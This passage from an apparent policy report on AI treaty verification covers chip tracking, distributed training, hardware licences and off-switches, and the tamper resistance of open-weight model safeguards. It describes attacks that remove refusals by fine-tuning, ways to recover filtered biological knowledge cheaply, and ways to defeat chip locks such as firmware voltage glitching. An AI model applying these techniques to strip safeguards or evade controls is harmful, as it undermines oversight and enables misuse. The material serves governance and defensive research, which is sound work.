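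Below that size, the list soon becomes too long to check. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of other American businesses use similar amounts of power. Serious training is possible at this level. An international group of researchers released BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022. According to Ansari, training it used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 0.15 MW. Searching electricity records also requires help from the local power company, which a government that was breaking an agreement would be unlikely to provide.

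Purchase records can reveal that chips exist before anyone knows where they are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit the size of a secret cluster, but the limit would be very high, since a million H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. A chip registry would lower the limit.

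Customs and financial records could help to reveal undeclared data centres. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for places that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need, and requiring banks to report unusual purchases. They note that in the early 2010s, one bank's report of suspicious activity led investigators to uncover a bribery scheme and resulted in the seizure of more than $100 million. At $30,000 each, 3,200 H100s would cost $96 million, which a bank should notice. A hundred would cost $3 million, a normal purchase for a university or a medium-sized company.

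*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on chips and their supply chain rather than on detecting secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. That seems right for new chips, but governments would still need to search for the millions already sold.

### People who know

A whistleblower can reveal a site of any size, but the chance that someone will report it depends on how many people know about it. If each person involved had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with 200 people (1 − 0.99^200) and 18 per cent with 20. These figures are probably too high, since anyone running a secret project would choose loyal staff, and their decisions would not be independent.

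Rewards may make people more likely to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can give people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A similar scheme for AI would have to protect people who report their own government, which is much harder than protecting people who report a bank. Some would need a way to leave the country with their families.

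Staff may not come forward on their own, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. These are most likely to help detect large projects, because staff at a declared laboratory who have never seen a secret site may still know that a dozen experienced colleagues have left for jobs nobody can describe. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

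National intelligence agencies can combine all these clues with intercepted messages and informants. They have found nuclear sites that inspectors had missed. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had acknowledged the plant to the IAEA only days earlier. Nobody outside the agencies knows how small a data centre they could find. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they do not think anyone could fully rule out a hidden site of that size.

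Intelligence is also awkward to use in an international agreement. A government that publishes its evidence may expose its source, but if it keeps the evidence secret, other governments have to take its claims on trust.

### Training at many sites

Satellites and electricity records are most useful for finding a large training run if it happens in one place. That has been a safe assumption because chips normally exchange results after every training step, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for these exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way over links of 60 megabits per second.

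Distributed training gets round the problem by making the exchanges rarer. The best-known method, DiLoCo, comes from a 2023 paper by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps. Each then works out how far its weights have moved, and the sites merge these changes. In the simplest version:

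new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

Here α controls the size of the merged update. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of all the sites' weights. Every site then starts the next round from the new weights. Merging every 500 steps cuts communication 500-fold, but the copies drift apart between merges, so the merged model learns a little less from each operation.

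The American company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. At most 14 participants were involved at once, with 112 H100s between them. They alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and merging their updates for 7 minutes. The run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well under a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

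By March 2026 the largest run of this kind was Covenant-72B, which had 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) compressed each update more than 146-fold and let anyone with suitable chips join without approval. A program tested whether each participant's update improved the model and rejected poor ones. About 20 participants supplied eight Nvidia B200 chips each, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026).

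Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula. This is eight times the compute used for INTELLECT-1, but a twentieth of the EU's threshold and about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent to Llama's 65.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and did worse on some tests of common sense.

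Another distributed project, Macrocosmos's Orion 100B, may have passed Covenant-72B since then. *Bittensor This Week*, published by the cryptocurrency news site TAO Daily, reports that Orion has 65 per cent of a data centre's efficiency. If the name refers to 100 billion parameters, the model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold, some 15 times as many as Covenant-72B used.

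### Whether dispersal defeats detection

Distributed training could make a search for large buildings pointless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres. At 1 kilowatt per chip, such a site would draw 5 megawatts, half the power of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect.

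Distributed training runs are also growing faster than frontier ones. Epoch AI found that the largest had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold.

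But spreading a run over more sites increases the number of chips it needs, because merging loses efficiency. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. The run in the worked example would then need about 4,800 H100s instead of 3,200. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times the original compute. The chips still have to come from the same few manufacturers, and purchase records apply to them wherever they are.

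Runs on home computers are even further from the frontier. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, could join and leave at any time. The system achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. But the run took only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which about 20 H100s could have done in the same time. At that pace, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than 40 years.

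Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to stop distributed training from growing, but that developers using it will probably not gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. That forecast is about companies and volunteers who recruit in public, so inspectors could find them through their websites. The public runs are weak evidence of what a government could achieve with its own chips and fast private cables, although it would still need enough chips.

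Dispersing a training run across many sites makes satellite imagery and electricity records much less useful for detecting it, but has a smaller effect on chip tracking. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would be looking for tens of thousands of missing data-centre chips, which is realistic if sales records are good. At 10^24 FLOP, they would be looking for a few hundred, and consumer chips, which most proposals leave out, would also start to matter.

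### Who can demand an inspection

Most of these methods produce suspicions that only a visit can settle. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request.

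No member has ever used this right. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The council could also make it pay for an inspection it judged abusive. The accused state might respond with a challenge of its own. It can also cover secret equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, so the result could be inconclusive. Members have preferred quieter methods. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the treaty's inspectors to test samples but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

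In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states do not call challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. They drew on a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. To get round this problem, they propose a new AI organisation that would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. A sufficiently unusual pattern in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

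They also want the treaty to stop members from obstructing each other's satellites and similar surveillance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such rules in their nuclear treaties, but all ten examples in the database come from bilateral agreements.

An automatic trigger for inspections would help with the politics, but someone has to decide what sets it off. If it covered the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each year, inspectors would make 100 to 300 needless visits, which is manageable for an organisation the size of the IAEA. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent each day, the system would collapse. Governments would also bargain over the settings, and those with most to hide would want fewer inspections triggered. Staffing would be difficult too, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn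 $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

A state can still refuse an inspection that is triggered automatically. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing the waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. An AI treaty with automatic inspections would need to settle in advance what happens when a state refuses one.

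## Chips that can limit or stop their own use

A state that refuses an inspection can keep its chips running during the diplomatic dispute. In December 2002, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA knew at once and could report this to the UN Security Council, but it could not stop North Korea from restarting the reactor a few weeks later. Seals and cameras only record interference, and as Ansari points out, the agency works with states' consent and cannot switch off a nuclear facility remotely.

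Several AI proposals go further than nuclear safeguards by building enforcement into the chip, which would slow down or stop unless somebody authorised its use. This could prevent violations that monitoring would only detect. It would also give whoever gives the authorisation power over other people's computers, which is what most objections are about.

### Licences that run out

The proposed chips need regular permission to run and stop when it fails to arrive. A chip that instead shut down on receiving a signal would be little use against a dishonest owner, who controls the chip's connections and could block the signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call an expiring licence the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

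Offline licensing applies this idea to a whole chip. The chip needs no live connection, because its owner can fetch the licence separately and load it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that works roughly as follows:

1. A regulator writes a short digital licence that names one chip and the amount of work it may do, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The owner loads the licence, and the chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which sits in memory that the owner cannot change.
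3. The chip checks that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted, so the owner cannot use a licence twice.
4. A meter in the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations.
5. When the count reaches the limit, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

Under a RAND scheme that Ansari summarises, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A licence for 4.4 × 10^15 cycles would last 30 days on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A smuggler with 32,000 H100s could normally finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, but at 1 per cent speed it would take about 25 years. Even at that speed, the same chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban, in 90 days. A treaty with a threshold that low would need to limit expired chips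 to less than 1 per cent of normal performance.

Much of the technology already exists. Intel has sold licences, under the name On Demand, that unlock extra functions in its processors. An earlier paper by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), estimated that some existing AI chips could support offline licensing within a year. The chips would need only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has the necessary security features.

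The firmware version is also the easiest to attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common method in which an attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this can accept the altered firmware. The attack may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

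A general licence also does not control what the owner computes. If the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 were licensed for one day, they could do 36 million chip-hours of work, enough for five runs of 10^25 FLOP. Offline licensing is therefore better suited to disabling stolen and smuggled chips than to enforcing a compute threshold on a licensed company. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests also using licences in case a government claims to have lost chips that it is secretly running. The other parties could refuse to renew the licences for those chips, which would not harm a government that had really lost them.

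### Limiting which chips can work together

Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a regulator could restrict that exchange instead of the chips themselves. In the fixed set proposal, chips come in an approved group, or pod, with fast links to each other and only a slow link to anything outside. They stop working if they detect an unapproved chip in the pod. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of other chips and connects to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator could later raise or lower.

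*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a pod of 128 chips whose outside connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the gradients that chips share during training. A single pod of H100s would need more than six years to finish a 10^25 FLOP training run.

Ansari mentions a proposal to limit links outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The fast links of an H100 carry 900 gigabytes per second. A full set of gradients for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending it through a single 1-gigabyte-per-second link would take 13.5 minutes at every training step. The same link could carry more than a hundred million words of text a second, because each word takes only a few bytes.

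Distributed training weakens this control more than any other in this group. With the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, the transfer would take less than six seconds, and DiLoCo would need a transfer only every few hundred steps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the fixed set and offline licensing as worth pursuing alongside more ambitious hardware, but Ansari quotes its warning that the long-term usefulness of networking limits is "increasingly questionable".

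Cheating could also take less work than with licences. Using 10,000 unlicensed chips requires defeating the lock on every one, while joining pods together may require tampering with only a few chips in each and using them to pass the combined updates between pods.

Pods would also need maintenance. At the rate of chip faults Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, a pod of 128 chips would have a fault about every seven weeks. Operators would need a secure way to add replacement chips, and a cheat could try to exploit that process.

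### Thousands of switches in one chip

A single lock on a chip gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small locks, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block would control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right place. The blocks would work independently:

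1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and blocks its function.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its function again.

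An attacker who disabled only some of the locks would have a chip that made constant errors. If a laboratory could bypass each block without damage 99.9 per cent of the time, and each attempt were independent, it would succeed in bypassing all 10,000 on about one chip in 22,000. The blocks also contain no secret key to steal, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

The locks would take up little space. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each block, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100, and the same share of its area if they are packed as densely as the rest. Ansari considers the allowance tight, because protection against voltage attacks and against eavesdropping on a circuit's power use needs extra circuitry. Blocks three times as large would still take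 up only 1.5 per cent of the chip.

A shared weakness is a bigger concern than size, because a flaw in the signature method or the theft of the issuer's key would unlock every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs in each chip, including one that relies on a long list of stored secrets instead of cryptography. Issuing licences would also be a big job. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block needed a new licence twice a day, the issuer would have to produce 20 billion signatures daily, about 230,000 a second, while protecting its key from the world's intelligence agencies.

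### A second processor that applies the rules

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would control what a chip computes as well as whether it runs. The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the idea. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the controls without permanently ruining the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

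The design puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor" that can read the data and instructions going in and out. The processors in a cluster could apply a compute threshold like this:

1. Each processor counts the operations that its chip performs.
2. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the processor attaches a signed receipt for the operations behind it.
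3. The receiving processor adds its own chip's work, taking care not to count anything twice.
4. At the end, the processors can sign a statement that the model took less than, say, 10^25 FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained it.

With that setting, FlexHEG only provides evidence. With another setting, the processors would block the first operation that took the run over the threshold. They could also stop a developer from copying a model's weights to ordinary chips, or halt training until the model had passed a test. Firmware updates, perhaps every three months, would deliver new rules, and a chip that missed an update would stop working.

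Such processors cannot enforce some rules. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Dalrymple originally hoped the chips could enforce the rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know where the chips were or who owned them. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably unachievable, at least at first, because nobody can yet write precise enough rules or build a trustworthy enough enclosure. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of where the chips were. FlexHEG would therefore supplement the methods in earlier sections but could not replace them.

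The enclosure is hard to engineer. A fine conducting mesh in its walls could detect drilling or cutting, and the device could respond by erasing its keys or destroying the chip with a voltage surge. IBM and Private Machines already sell small security processors with the highest rating under an American standard for tamper protection. But an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. If false alarms destroyed 0.1 per cent of 100,000 chips each year, the owner would lose about $3 million worth at $30,000 each. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably break the best enclosures available today, though they cannot estimate what it would cost per device.

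### How close these mechanisms are to use

Ansari's April 2026 review sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build the "speculative" ones.

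| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of sites | Currently deployable |
| Export controls | Currently deployable |
| Limits on networking outside the chip | Near-term |
| Limits on networking inside the chip, as in a fixed set | Speculative |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

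Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty between rivals are generally the least mature. Governments can already regulate companies at home through cloud records and customer checks. A treaty would benefit most from compute meters in chips, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches, which all still need R&D. The main exception is physical inspection, which a treaty needs and inspectors could start now. These ratings are one engineer's reading of the published literature, and secret work by companies or governments may be further along.

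The hardware could take most of a decade to become common enough to matter. Ansari uses 2024 estimates by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who thought leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If companies began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for circuits built into new chips, based partly on their estimate of how quickly new generations of chips replace old ones.

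Ansari thinks this leaves almost no time to spare. Governments can impose a design on the whole industry only while a few manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that advantage to fade between about 2032 and 2036. The dates are guesses, but even if they are wrong, a longer delay means more chips sold without the new circuits.

Adding equipment to existing chips would be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that one version of FlexHEG could be ready in less than two years and then added to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, a replaceable part that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. They also mention an existing prototype that monitors a chip's power use from outside, though this is far from a sealed device that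 can stop a training run. When Ansari wrote, nobody had manufactured the full FlexHEG design or Petrie's off-switches, or tested either against physical attack.

### Evidence of tampering, or resistance to it

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to interfere with, while tamper-evident hardware shows that somebody has interfered. Nuclear inspectors rely mainly on evidence of tampering. For example, an IAEA metal seal can hold the ends of a wire looped through a container's lid. The agency photographs the unique pattern of marks inside the seal before use, then checks the marks against the photograph when an inspector brings the seal back. A thief can cut the wire in seconds, but replacing the seal without leaving a trace is much harder.

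Ansari argues that AI chips need only meet this standard against states. Ansari concedes that a state with specialised laboratories can probably defeat the protection on any chip it owns. But the state would have to tamper with each chip separately, and a large training run needs thousands of chips. Tampering on that scale would leave traces that inspectors could find later, and a state that wanted to hide its cheating would not take that risk.

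The part about detection is sound, because random checks like those used for a chip inventory would very probably include at least one of several thousand altered chips. The inspector would still have to recognise the damage, which might mean taking the chips apart.

It is less certain that a state would have to attack its chips one by one. A software flaw might work on all of them, or someone could plant a weakness during design or manufacture. Every chip in a production run would then have that weakness, and inspectors would find no sign of tampering because nobody had touched the finished chips. Inspectors could dismantle sample chips and compare them with the design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same checks on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two give. These precautions would matter most between the United States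 and China, because each distrusts the other's chips.

The argument also applies only to states that want to avoid being caught. North Korea interfered with the seals openly in 2002. Petrie and Aarne accept that tamper evidence is enough when a chip is used to verify past work. But if a chip has to guarantee its owner's future behaviour, they want tampering to disable it permanently before the owner can get past the controls. So Ansari makes a good case for FlexHEG as a source of evidence, but doesn't show that off-switches would restrain a government that had decided to leave a treaty.

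### Who would hold the keys

Whoever issues the licences could stop the chips from working. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so the first issuer would probably be the US government or a company subject to US law. A country that ran its hospitals, banks and ministries on imported chips would depend on the US government's continued approval. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable, and regards it as a political problem that better engineering cannot solve. A government could also use licences against its own citizens, for instance by refusing them to a critical newspaper or a rival company.

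The security objection, including Nvidia's warning about kill switches and hackers, applies to these designs even if the issuer is honest. Petrie acknowledges that someone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable every chip. A fault in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work. Petrie's remedies include backup copies of the key in different countries and separate keys for different batches of chips. Licences that lasted for days would let operators keep working through a break in communications, but would also give a violator days of computing after the issuer refused to renew.

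The usual reply to both objections is to divide control among several governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution about any verification tool that could also be used for enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. The effect depends heavily on how many signatures a licence needs. With five governments, each holding one key:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Keys a thief must steal | Keys a saboteur must destroy |
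|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If a signature from one of the five governments is enough to license chips, no government can shut down another's chips, but each can license its own while breaking the rules. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop everyone's computing. Requiring three of the five seems the most sensible of these options, though a violator with two loyal allies could still keep its chips running. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out a detailed design for sharing this authority, including what happens when a government doesn't reply.

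*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that blocs of states could each hold the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. They would not expect to use this power often, but it would give countries that were falling behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. To limit abuse, the paper proposes that governments put the controls only in specialised AI chips, never in phones or personal computers, and that small clusters always keep working without a licence.

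*International Security Applications* argues that building enforcement into the chips could make a treaty less durable, even though no member could change the rules alone. One state could secretly find a way to unlock its chips and then refuse to sign any update that would fix the flaw. Its rivals would remain bound by the rules while it pulled ahead. Under an agreement that relied on verification alone, the rivals could resume their own training as soon as they detected the violation, so the violator would gain less.

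The paper supports this with a simple model of a race between two powers, in which the existing balance of power is worth 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe 0. A state that breaks the agreement first and has a 75 per cent chance of winning can expect 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, slightly more than the 1 it gets by staying in. If the race also carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the figure falls to about 1.01, which is almost no advantage. Anything that reduces the first violator's chance of winning, such as a quick response by the other side, makes the agreement more stable.

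The paper makes an exception for a violation too fast for anyone to respond to, such as one that gave a state a decisive advantage within hours. Only chips that prevented the violation would be useful in that case. It considered such a violation implausible in 2025.

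## Safeguards built into open-weight models

Licences and locks in chips might restrain someone who wants to train a large model, but they do little about a model that people have already downloaded, because it runs on ordinary hardware and modifying it takes far fewer chips than training it did. A company that keeps its weights private can use separate filters to check each question and answer, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without such filters. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be part of the weights and keep working however users modify them.

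### Why refusals do not last

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes how it responds but leaves most of what it has learned in the weights. A short round of further training can then reward the model for answering instead.

Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the effect of rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals fell to almost none, while the model's score on a difficult science test held up.

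*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection against tampering. It scored the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 1, and excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than a tenth. Every model, including the five with extra protection, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Even training on harmless data made the models more willing to give harmful answers, so a company that adapts a model to its own business can weaken the safeguards by accident.

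Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of training it themselves. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that users had fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

### Tamper resistance as a cost

A model safeguard is tamper-resistant if it keeps working when someone with full access to the weights tries to remove it. No known safeguard does this indefinitely. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so developers can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous". A tamper-resistant safeguard is therefore a cost imposed on the person who modifies the model:

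cost of removal = computing + data + skilled work

Researchers mostly measure how much computing it takes to remove a safeguard, in tokens or training steps. In each step, the software runs the model on a batch of text and adjusts its weights once. The number of tokens in a batch varies between experiments, so a defence that lasts 1,000 steps in one study may be weaker than one that lasts 500 in another.

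A built-in safeguard protects against people who cannot or will not pay to remove it. The most anyone would pay is what it would cost to get the same ability another way, such as by using a different open-weight model that lacks the safeguard or training a similar model from scratch.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The most successful method so far is to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes open models.

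The researchers used a language model to extract a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. A simple program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The strict filter discarded all such documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents intended for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

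The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered data. It tested them on published multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version, in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

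O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out of the training data. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100, and that a single fine-tuning run of this length costs about $50. By the 6ND formula, the run takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model.

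O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not many and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think data may be the greater obstacle. The questions and documents they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for subjects where the important knowledge is scarce, but nobody has yet measured how good the data must be for an attack to work.

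For some models, the data needed to undo filtering is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences as a chatbot learns from words. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, then restored nearly all the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100 GPU, or about $80.

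Developers can also filter individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents, which lets them keep the rest of a useful article that contains one dangerous passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that this suppressed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other capabilities, and that it worked better in larger models. They advise against making it a model's only safeguard.

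### Removing knowledge afterwards

A developer that filters training data has to train the model from the beginning. To avoid that expense, researchers have tried to remove knowledge from finished models, an approach called unlearning. One common method trains the model so that text on the unwanted topic produces a random pattern of internal signals, while other text still produces the normal signals. Another method, circuit breaking, redirects the signals that harmful text produces so that they no longer resemble the originals.

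A model treated in this way can appear to know as little as a filtered one, but its knowledge is much easier to recover. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the forbidden biology, its knowledge of that biology soon returned. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This suggests that unlearning mostly blocks access to the knowledge, while filtering leaves little of it in the model.

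In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a more elaborate method called TAR, for "tampering attack resistance". It rehearses the attack during training:

1. The software copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how much of the unwanted ability the copy has regained.
3. It adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
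4. It also trains the original on ordinary material to preserve its other abilities, and then repeats the cycle.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that models protected with TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Two other teams later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and left models less fluent. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Tamirisa's team had protected with TAR. It scored about 18 per cent on a general-knowledge test, against 45 per cent for the unprotected model, though roughly 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. The protection lowered the worst harmfulness score only from 0.88 to 0.76, and some of that drop may reflect the model's reduced capability. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

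Inventors' results for other methods have fared similarly. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but Casper and colleagues say that independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred at best. Outsiders can look for attacks other than the ones the inventor designed the defence for and tested it against. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning are also weak against kinds of tampering that take fewer resources and leave the weights unchanged.

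Casper and colleagues suggest that these methods might last longer if developers applied them during the main stage of training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this in November. The researchers filtered out medical documents, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, and trained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the discarded documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

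An attacker then had to fine-tune the model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about 20 times as many tokens as for one protected by filtering alone. For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it took only three times as many, so the method may work better in larger models. The method reduced general performance very little. But even the 1-billion-parameter model needed only 2.1 million tokens, which one H100 can process in about half a minute, so the method is not yet a practical barrier.

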